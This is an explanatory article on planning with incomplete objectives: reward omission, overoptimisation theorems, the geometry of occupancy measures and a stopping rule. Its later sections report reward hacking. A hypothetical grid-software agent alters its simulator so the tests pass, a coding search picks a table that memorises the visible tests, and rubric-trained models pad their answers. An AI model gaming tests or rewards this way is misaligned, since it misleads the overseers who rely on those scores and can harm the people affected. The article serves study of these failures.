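# Planning with an incomplete objective: how an omission becomes a loss, and how a set of different policies can hedge against it

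## Planning when the objective leaves something out

Planning, in artificial intelligence and operations research, means working out in advance how a machine or an organisation should act. The planner, usually a program, needs a model of what each action leads to and a rule for scoring the results. It then searches for the behaviour with the highest score. Such calculations can produce delivery routes, insulin doses and robot movements.

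People who write a planner's scoring rule rarely include everything they care about. The rule given to the planner is the *stated objective* (also called the proxy or the known objective in papers). The full standard by which they would judge the result is the *true objective*. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the term *unmentioned attribute* for something that matters under the true objective but is left out of the stated one. When there is an unmentioned attribute, a planner can correctly find the highest-scoring plan and still return one that they would reject.

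### States, actions and long-run averages

The standard model for planning when outcomes are partly random is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a), a number that scores taking a in s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action.

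A policy may run forever, so its total reward is often infinite and can't be used to compare it with other policies. Two alternatives are to give later rewards less weight, or to take the limit of the average reward per step as the run gets longer. In *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning*, Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues (2020) explain when this limit exists. It always does if there are finitely many states and actions and the policy does not change over time. If every policy also ends up circulating in a single group of states, the average does not depend on the starting state.

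The *occupancy measure* of a policy, written ρ(s, a), is the long-run share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a. Ghasemi, Scope Crafts and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Plans are Better than One*, use it as a full description of a policy's long-run behaviour. The shares add up to one, and the policy's average reward follows from them directly:

value = Σ ρ(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

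Mathematicians call such a sum an inner product and write it ⟨ρ, r⟩. Suppose a working machine breaks down with probability 1/10 at each step, and a broken machine is repaired with probability 1/2 at each step. Over a long run, breakdowns and repairs must balance, so the machine is working 5/6 of the time and broken 1/6 of the time. If each working step earns 12 and each broken step costs 6, the value is 5/6 × 12 − 1/6 × 6 = 9.

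The same balancing condition limits which shares are possible in general. The share of time spent in a state must equal the share of time in which the system arrives there:

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = Σ P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′), with the right-hand sum over all s′ and a′.

In an MDP where every policy settles into one group of states, any set of non-negative shares that satisfies this condition and adds up to one corresponds to some policy. That policy's probability of taking action a in state s is ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of time spent in s. If the policy leaves s for good, this total is zero, and the choice of action there has no effect on the average. The best policy can therefore be found by maximising a linear score under linear constraints. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

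The occupancy measure records behaviour and not rewards, so anyone who has it can score the same behaviour with a different reward without planning again.

### The reward nobody wrote down

Write the true reward as the stated reward plus a remainder u that nobody wrote down:

r_true(s, a) = r(s, a) + u(s, a).

Because the value is a sum, it splits in the same way: ⟨ρ, r_true⟩ = ⟨ρ, r⟩ + ⟨ρ, u⟩. The planner maximises only the first term. Suppose the machine above makes a noise that does 3 units of harm to the neighbours on every step it runs. Then u is −3 on running steps, ⟨ρ, u⟩ is −2.5, and the true value is 6.5, although the planner computes 9.

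The split is algebraically trivial, since u is whatever remains after subtracting r. It is informative only if r is correct about what it covers. The states must also be detailed enough to include what people care about. If a robot's map does not distinguish a lawn from a flower bed, no function of the mapped states can capture exactly when the robot did damage. This is sometimes easy to fix. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) points out that when people care about the order in which a robot visits places, designers can add a record of past visits to the state.

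It follows from this split that the unstated parts of two policies' values can differ by at most the largest magnitude of u times the total difference between their occupancy measures. Policies with similar occupancy measures therefore do about equally well or badly on whatever the designers left out, even if no one knows what that was.

Papers differ on what a planner should assume about u. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a true reward that is too complex to codify exactly. It treats this reward as random and the proxy as an approximation to it. Mechergui and Sreedharan doubt that a single true reward always exists. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, after which it can't act again. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor confuses the two. Any reward that makes the robot press the correct switch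 will look wrong to the supervisor. The example depends on rewarding the press itself. A reward for reaching the safe state would lead the robot to the correct switch and also look right to the supervisor, who would be mistaken only about the switches. Still, the example illustrates that people judge a reward function through their beliefs about the machine, and those beliefs can be false.

### Why parts go missing

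Economists met the same problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. The order has no terms for a hurricane that destroys the crop or for peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete. They apply several of the economists' explanations for such gaps to reward functions. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and because working out and coding each one takes effort, they leave out some that they could think of. Contracts omit some terms because no court could verify them, and reward functions similarly omit rewards that no known learning technique can implement. A designer may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to revise the reward after seeing the system at work. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable,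 and largely unavoidable".

Designers leave many things out of an objective because those things are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that ranks posts for users, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to count, quality and diversity take money and effort to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers settle for revenue and quality. Ghasemi and colleagues give privacy as another reason for omissions. A resident may have a good reason for wanting quiet at two in the afternoon but not want to explain it to a robotics company. A designer may also omit an outcome because they wrongly believe it is impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

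Even people planning for themselves forget many of their objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list their objectives in choosing a degree programme, then showed them a master list of 28 and asked which ones mattered to them. On average, the 62 students with usable answers had listed 6.0 of their relevant objectives and recognised another 7.6 only when they saw the master list. Seventy-one per cent had missed at least one of their top five.

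A list of plausible items encourages people to tick them, so the number of missed objectives might overstate the problem. The paper's third study partly addresses this. Students had a week to think about their objectives for a summer internship, a choice they were then facing, and later rated each objective from 1 to 9. Objectives they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4 and those they had missed averaged 6.8, while a bogus objective the researchers had added averaged 2.9, so the missed objectives did matter to them. All the participants were business students, though, and the "half" they missed doesn't tell us how much an engineering team would miss, since a team has reviewers but has to guess at other people's wishes.

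In a later survey, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*) asked students why they had missed objectives when choosing a poster. Students attributed the omissions to thinking too narrowly in about 49% of the usable answers, and to thinking too shallowly in 36%. In the experiments that followed, people listed more objectives when they were given category names to work through, or when they were warned that important objectives were missing and challenged to do better.

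Asking a language model to list the objectives does not remove the problem. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six decisions that professional analysts had already published analyses of. The lists' median completeness score was 2.75 out of 7, and the lists for automated driving included neither speed nor comfort. A longer prompt that spelled out the need for completeness helped very little. Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4o Mini, so the score is a poor guide to what current models would produce. Keeney, who wrote one of the published analyses, also judged the model's lists for that case "better than most individuals could create".

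More recently, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write answer keys and test suites, which then define what counts as correct for other systems. Omission was the most common error. When models reviewed lists with planted faults, they caught wrongly added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can see an added entry and challenge it, but finding a missing one means redoing the author's work. The models wrote their keys in one pass without extended reasoning, and reasoning closed the gap in a test where a compact rule defined the right answers. Answer keys also differ from reward functions. Still, nobody has a compact rule for what residents want from a delivery robot, and human reviewers seem likely to miss omissions for the same reason.

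### Omission, wrong weights and wrong measures

Omission is one of several ways a stated objective can be faulty. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also wants gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration raises emissions. An objective with the *wrong weights* includes both terms but penalises hard acceleration too lightly. An objective with a *wrong measure* uses average vehicle speed as a stand-in for commuting time. An objective with an *omission* has no term for acceleration.

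The traffic setting comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which sorts the faults a little differently, into misweighting, "ontological" errors (using a different measure for the same concept) and errors of scope, such as monitoring speed only on highways and so pushing congestion into local streets. Omission has no class of its own, and the paper classifies a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as an ontological error. This hides a difference that matters to a planner, because political cost is a separate concern from health and the economy, not another measure of them. An error of scope works like an omission confined to the places nobody monitors.

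In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list eight checks for a reward function. One is specifically for missing attributes, because the function gives no weight to any outcome it does not include. Another compares the function's ranking of two trips with the ranking people would give. They could run this second check on nine published reward functions, and seven ranked a drive that crashes halfway above a car that stays parked. A heavier penalty for collisions would correct that ranking.

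An omission is formally a weight of zero, but it needs a different repair from other wrong weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how to build a reward in three steps. Designers first list objectives, asking why each one matters, so that "avoid tolls" leads back to "minimize cost", and find measurable variables for them. An omission or a wrong measure can enter here. They then use what they know of cause and effect among the variables to pick a subset that is easier to work with and still accounts for the others. Finally, they fit the weights by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary trips, and each answer rules out some of the remaining weightings. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables, so wrong weights are a tractable problem. But the questions describe each trip only by its listed variables.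 If noise is not on the list, neither trip in any pair has a noise level, so no number of answers can show that noise matters to people.

### A delivery robot

In this example, a robot delivers parcels on a housing estate. Its stated objective rewards prompt deliveries and penalizes energy use. The residents care about one other thing, which the designers left out. It is either damage to their flower beds or noise, each with probability one half. The robot can choose from five policies. The two cost columns below show how much each policy loses under each possibility, in the same units as the stated score.

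| Policy | Stated score | Cost if flower beds matter | Cost if noise matters | True value, flower beds | True value, noise | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| B | 9.9 | 8 | 1 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 5 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The planner has only the column of stated scores, so it picks A. The average true value of A is (2 + 9)/2 = 5.5, while C and D both average 6. The stated scores are accurate, with the right weights and sound measures, and A is the best policy for deliveries. The loss arises entirely because the planner lacked the other two columns. B takes the same short cut through the gardens as A, with a trivial change of route, so it has the same drawbacks.

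Ghasemi and colleagues posed a planning problem with two objectives, a known one to optimise and an unknown one held by the person who will live with the plan. They proposed that the planner return several policies, different from one another but all close to the best on the known objective, and let that person choose.

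## Why optimising harder can lower the true value

When the delivery robot's five policies are ordered by stated score, from E at 3 to A at 10, their average true values are −2, 6, 6, 5.4 and 5.5. A planner that moves from E to D gains 8 units of true value. Moving from D to C gains nothing, and moving from C to A loses half a unit. *Overoptimisation* means optimising the stated objective past the point where the true value starts to fall.

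Five invented policies can't show how often this happens, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out conditions under which it must happen. They argue that the things people value compete for the same limited resources, so a planner can increase what the objective mentions by reducing what it leaves out.

### The model and its two theorems

In the model, L numbers describe the state of the world, one for each attribute that people value. The true objective U rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents limited resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once it reaches zero, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

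The designers choose J of these attributes, with J smaller than L, and give a robot a stated objective that depends only on those J and rises with each of them. The robot changes the world gradually, always stays within the constraint, and in the long run brings the stated score as close as possible to its upper limit (or raises it forever, if there is no limit). The results apply to any search method that meets these conditions.

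By Theorem 1, if the robot's changes converge on a final state, every attribute the objective doesn't mention ends at its floor. To see why, suppose a ranking system's objective mentions revenue but not diversity, and the system settles in a state where the posts it shows are still somewhat diverse. It could raise its stated score by cutting diversity slightly and using the freed space for posts that earn more revenue, so it would not have settled there.

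This doesn't establish harm, because the floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, for every number u, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, some unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. If both conditions hold, then for any u, however low, the robot eventually drives the true value down to u or lower. How low the floor must be depends on u and on the stated objective. If the stated score fluctuates instead of settling, the theorem guarantees only that the true value keeps returning to such lows.

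The proof uses the same exchange as Theorem 1. The feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, so one of them has the highest stated score. If the floor leaves room, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute of that state slightly and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. The new state is feasible and has a higher stated score than any state in the set, so it must be worth less than u. As the robot keeps pushing the stated score towards its upper limit, it eventually passes the highest score that any feasible state worth at least u can reach, and from then on the true value is below u.

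Compactness is necessary as well as sufficient. If some attribute could grow forever while the state stayed feasible and worth at least u, the designers could use that attribute alone as the objective. The robot could then increase it forever, and the true value would keep returning to u. If an attribute could fall forever without taking the true value below u, the designers could safely omit it and include all the others in the objective.

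Compactness is hard to check directly, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler condition that guarantees it. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ). The set is compact if three things hold:

- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- No attribute's sensitivity ever rises as the attribute grows, and each tends to zero.
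- The resource cost of one more unit of any attribute stays above some fixed positive number.

As a robot puts more resources into the attributes its objective mentions, each further gain in them matters less, while each resulting loss in the omitted attributes matters at least as much as the one before.

### The recommendation system in numbers

Their worked example is the post-ranking system whose designers mention only revenue and quality. Its true value is the sum of revenue, quality and the two attributes left out, diversity and community well-being. Because user attention and page space are limited, the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100.

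To work through the example by hand, suppose revenue and quality both equal a, and diversity and well-being both equal c. When the system uses all its resources, 2a² + 2c² = 100, so a² + c² = 50. The stated score is 2a and the true value is 2a + 2c.

| a (revenue, quality) | c (diversity, well-being) | Stated score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
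| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system begins with something like a chronological ranking, which has plenty of diversity and well-being. The stated score rises at every step, but the true value rises only until a = 5 and then falls, because each further increase in a reduces c by more. A small increase in a lowers c by a/c times that amount, and this ratio grows from 1/7 at the start to 7 at a = 7. The last 0.14 of stated score, a gain of 1%, lowers the true value by 1.86, nearly a third of its total fall from the peak.

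Mentioning a different pair in the objective would not have prevented the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every possible pair, and each one eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

The loss in the table is limited, though, because c cannot go below zero. The true value therefore can't fall below 14.14, which is 1.86 less than at the start and 5.86 less than at the peak. Squared costs only make sense down to zero, since a negative amount of diversity would use up resources again. The loss can be unlimited only if an attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources as it falls.

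Suppose the objective mentions attribute a but omits attribute c. Reaching a takes a² units from a budget of 100, and each unit of c takes 10, so c = 10 − a²/10. As the robot increases a from zero, the true value a + c rises from 10 to a peak of 12.5 at a = 5, then falls back to 10 when c reaches zero. If c can fall to −80, the robot continues to a = 30 and the true value ends at −50. If c can fall to −150, the true value ends at −110.

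The size of the possible loss depends on how bad the things the objective leaves out can get. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the average true reward can never be lower than the worst single reward, but that worst reward may itself be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes an imaginary coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The result could be a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to do such damage, because even getting a code change accepted takes skill.

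### Where the assumptions give way

Some attributes help each other instead of competing. Suppose users leave a site that has become unpleasant, so that revenue and quality can never exceed twice the level of diversity and well-being (a ≤ 2c). The system then protects diversity and well-being, but only as far as revenue and quality depend on them. The highest stated score now comes at a = 6.32 and c = 3.16, where the true value is 18.97. The system still goes past the peak true value of 20, but it loses about 1 unit instead of almost 6.

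Other attributes have nothing to do with the stated score. Of the delivery robot's five policies, policy A damages flower beds the most but is one of the two quietest, because crossing the gardens saves time and making more noise would not deliver a parcel any sooner. Theorem 1 implies that every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor, under the assumption that the robot can turn a loss in any attribute into a gain in a mentioned one. In practice, this assumption is worth checking for each attribute, since the omissions to worry about are those where a loss would make the stated score easier to achieve.

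Spare resources postpone the harm. If the ranking system starts with all four attributes at 3, the true value is 12 and the squares of the attributes sum to only 36, well below the limit of 100. The system can raise revenue and quality to 6.40 each without lowering diversity or well-being, which brings the true value to 18.81. After that, it can raise revenue and quality further only by lowering the other two. Even if it continues until diversity and well-being reach their floor, the true value ends at 14.14, which is still above the initial 12. People who start with spare resources can therefore gain from an incomplete objective, even an overoptimised one, when the floor is not too low.

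If resources never ran out, or if the stated score stopped rising beyond some target, the robot would have no reason either to reduce the unmentioned attributes or to protect them, so a delivery robot with all day to finish its round can still drive over the flower beds.

Both theorems also describe where optimisation ends up, but not how soon it gets there. A real planner may stop long before the true value starts to fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same model to prove that a robot can increase the true value if it leaves the unmentioned attributes unchanged, or if people keep revising its objective as it works.

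### Simulated roads, epidemics and patients

Pan and colleagues tested in 2022 whether stronger optimisation lowers the true value in practice. They trained agents in four simulated settings using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. In the traffic setting, the agent controlled the acceleration of some cars on a highway. In the epidemic setting, it could tighten, relax or keep social-distancing rules each day for a population based on data from Austin, Texas. In the third setting, it chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth was Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies.

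The researchers wrote a true reward and one or more faulty stated rewards for each setting, making nine pairs in all. They trained agents on the stated reward in each pair and scored them on both rewards.

| Setting | Fault in the stated reward | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for hard acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
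| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | – |
| Epidemic | No term for political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No | – |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

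The true reward fell in one of the four cases with wrong weights and in four of the five with other faults. Nine hand-made examples are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a penalty that is too small still discourages the behaviour somewhat, while a missing penalty doesn't discourage it at all.

The main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As the networks grew, the stated reward generally went up and the true reward often went down. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a highway from a ramp, and the stated reward was average speed. Smaller networks merged their car, which slowed the others slightly, while larger ones left it stopped on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp never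 got anywhere. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

In the epidemic setting, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it also meant strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness. The stated reward did not include the resulting political damage.

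Factors other than size also lowered the true reward. Giving the cars finer control over acceleration lowered it while leaving the stated reward about the same. More testing for infection, which gave the epidemic agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly and hardly changed the stated one. Longer training on a Riverraid reward that put too little weight on smoothness first raised the true reward and later lowered it, although Pan and colleagues list that reward among the harmless ones.

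A bad objective can still correlate with the true one, so checking the correlation may not catch it. In most of these settings, the two rewards had a strong positive correlation, but the true reward still fell. The correlation was also weaker for fully trained agents than for agents early in training. It depends on which states the agent visits, and optimisation steers the agent towards unusual ones.

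Riverraid supplies the counterexample. One stated reward favoured staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score, which normally comes from destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. Surviving happened to help with scoring. (Some agents did find a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it is perfectly safe.)

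All these results depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the insulin setting, it was the patient's expected costs. Larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall, even counting the $1,350 price of an emergency visit. A patient with good insurance would probably consider that an improvement.

### Language models trained against a checklist

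People now optimise hard against incomplete objectives mainly in work on large language models. Many questions have no answer that a program can check, so developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another language model judge which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, two judges used the same criteria to grade the models' answers to a separate set of questions. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that cost 20 times as much and was not used in training.

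On medical questions, both scores for an 8-billion-parameter model rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had dropped by 21.5 points at step 600. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Claude, the stronger judge, may mark more harshly than GPT-4o mini, the training judge, but constant harshness would have lowered Claude's scores throughout rather than making them fall while GPT-4o mini's rose. Yang and colleagues did only one run for each setting, though the stronger judge's score declined in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

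Both judges used the same criteria, so the divergence came from measuring those criteria poorly, not from an omission in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two faults in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one model with a much more accurate judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model's medical answers with those of the original model. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

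On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 in completeness but got worse by 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance, 2.91 in conciseness and 1.02 in overall quality.

The content of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that required the judge to check that a claim was true or that something undesirable was absent. Listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble is much harder than listing the facts it should include. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew much longer and included more false claims. The trade-off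 is similar to the one in the recommendation example, since the answers became more complete but less accurate and took longer to read.

The evidence is limited because the panel consists of language models, which may all favour short answers. A doctor who wanted a thorough reply might not mind the loss of conciseness, though the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse. The link between the rubrics' make-up and the decline is also only a correlation, because nobody retrained the model on a rubric with more penalties.

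A more accurate judge removed more than half of the loss in overall quality, but the rest remained even though that judge applied the rubric well. In a comparison of four training runs, quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 with the less accurate judge and by 0.95 with the more accurate one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively.

A hidden score can have the same gap as the stated one. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested their models on HealthBench, an independent set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The medical model trained with the accurate judge kept improving on HealthBench until the last checkpoint. But HealthBench also puts most of its weight (76.1%) on what an answer contains, so a team that relied on it as an outside check would have found nothing wrong.

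### Coding agents and hidden tests

Software tests depend less on a judge's taste. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked one feature at a time. A second set of tests, hidden from the agents, combined the features as real users would but required nothing beyond the specification.

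Agents passed almost all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate was 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

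In one run, a search program repeatedly asked OpenAI's agent Codex for new versions of a compiler for the C programming language and selected the one with the best score on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version was a 2,900-line table that stored the expected output for each visible test program. The search selected the table because it passed 97% of the visible tests, although it passed none of the hidden ones.

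Such blatant cheating was rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped results could not find columns that came from joining two tables.

An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include in an appendix, tracked this gap over time. Agents rewrote kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, to make them faster. The visible score was the speed of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model with it. After 10 steps, the success rate was 26.4 points higher on the visible score than on the hidden one, and after 100 steps the difference was 57.8 points. The study counts any visible gain without a hidden gain as a failure, so some of these changes were useless rather than harmful. Still, the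 extra 90 steps produced much less real improvement than the visible score suggested.

Gaps like these have more than one cause. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of how language models exploit tests, cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones does not prove an exploit. The agent may have tried to do the task properly and fallen short. Zhao and colleagues checked this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If omission were the only cause, this should have closed the gap. On a database task the gap shrank from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, probably because those combinations were hard to get right. These agents ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026, and today's models would probably get more of these combinations right.

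A clearer case of omission comes from a different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers checked it against a well-known suite of more than 900 programs, and it passed them all. On the benchmark, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the extra failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so passing it did not require the compiler to detect errors. There is no sign that optimisation made error detection worse. Error detection was at its lowest level from the beginning and stayed there, so stopping earlier would not have prevented the loss.

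Hidden tests can also miss faults. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such exploits, includes three cases in which Claude Code used a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Its programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests because the test cases covered the problem poorly.

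## Deciding how hard to optimise

If the stated value of every policy is close to its true value, a planner can safely optimise the stated objective fully. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) includes a short proof. Suppose the two values differ by at most ε for every policy. The policy with the highest true value then has a stated value at most ε below its true value. The planner chooses a policy with at least as high a stated value, and that policy's true value is at most ε below its stated value. The planner therefore loses at most 2ε of true value compared with the best policy.

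The omission makes the delivery robot's average true values lower than its stated scores, by between 2 (policy D) and 5 (policy E). Subtracting 3.5 from every stated score leaves the ranking unchanged and brings each error within 1.5, so full optimisation can lose at most 3. It actually loses 0.5. The limit of 3 depends on how much the gap between stated score and true value varies between policies, not on the gap's overall size.

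However, the bound has to hold for every policy the planner could choose, including those nobody has tried. A small error on tested behaviour is not enough, because optimisation tends to lead to untested behaviour. Designers who can't be confident that the bound holds for every policy may want to stop the planner early.

### Two directions in a polytope

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping point from the geometry of occupancy measures. An occupancy measure can be treated as a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid that may have many dimensions. Each corner is a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in a given state. (They count later steps for less instead of using long-run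 shares, but the geometry works the same way.)

A reward function is a direction in this space. A policy's value is the inner product ⟨ρ, r⟩, so it rises fastest when the point ρ moves along r and stays constant when ρ moves at right angles to r. The angle θ between the stated and true rewards measures how much they disagree, counting only the part of each direction that policies can move along. If θ is zero, the two rewards rank all policies identically. If the omitted reward u is at right angles to the stated reward, θ is 45° when the two are equally large and about 27° when u is half as large.

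Suppose a planner starts from a random policy inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the stated score fastest. At first it moves straight along the stated direction, and the true value also rises as long as θ is below 90°. When it reaches a face of the polytope, for instance because it has stopped using some action, it turns and moves along the face. The new direction may point away from the true reward, and the true value then begins to fall. Running out of spare resources has the same effect in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

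The planner turns again each time it reaches a new face, and the stated score never rises faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it. If a later leg were steeper, a straight path from the start of the earlier leg to the end of the later one would have been steeper than the earlier leg, and the planner would have taken it. The risk of losing true value therefore grows as optimisation continues. Real training methods follow this path only roughly.

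### The stopping rule

If a leg of the path is at an angle φ to the stated direction, the true direction can be at most φ + θ away from that leg. The true value can fall only if this sum exceeds 90°. This leads to a test that uses only the stated reward and θ. The planner should stop before the first step for which

(gain in stated value) / (distance between the two occupancy measures) < sin θ · ‖r‖,

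where ‖r‖ is the length of the stated reward's direction within the polytope. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it right.)

For example, suppose θ = 30° and ‖r‖ = 1, so the threshold is 0.5. The path has three legs, each one unit long. The polytope is flat, so the true direction could be 30° to either side of the stated one.

| Leg | Angle to stated direction | Stated gain | True gain, true reward on near side | True gain, true reward on far side |
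|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 40° | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 70° | 0.34 | 0.77 | −0.17 |

The planner stops after leg 2, because leg 3 gains only 0.34 per unit of distance. If the true reward is within θ of the stated one, the true value cannot have fallen along the way. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that, when each leg is no steeper than the last, this stopping point has the best worst-case true value of any policy on the path.

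Stopping here avoids a possible loss of 0.17 but gives up a possible gain of 0.77. If both sides are equally likely, leg 3 would gain 0.30 on average. In general, when the true direction is equally likely to lie on any side of the stated one, the average true value rises as long as the stated value does. The rule therefore suits people who can't accept a fall more than people who want the best average. But when the objective is missing something, the sides are often not equally likely. If the omitted attributes compete with the stated ones for resources, the far side is more likely.

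### What the rule needs and what it costs

To use the rule, designers need an upper limit on θ. If their limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and the result can be as bad as if the planner had never stopped. If it is too high, the planner is safe but stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, if the reward was learned, or from an expensive evaluation such as expert judgement. Expert judgement seems better where designers may have overlooked an attribute, because experts can react to whole behaviours, whereas data about the listed attributes may not reveal that one is missing. The planner also needs the occupancy measures. In large environments it has to estimate them from simulated runs, which is slow and adds noise.

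The experiments used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and MDPs with random transitions. The researchers drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as true, and blended the two to make stated rewards at various distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true value rose and then fell. Larger angles between the stated and true rewards made the drop worse, while the number of states made no significant difference. Because the rewards were random, the 19.3% is not an estimate of how often objectives written by people would fail.

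The stopping rule prevented the drop in every case, but it usually gave up some true reward. The ranges below cover two ways of varying how hard the planner optimises.

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Grids with random rewards | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Grids with one cost-free path | 41% | 36–37% |
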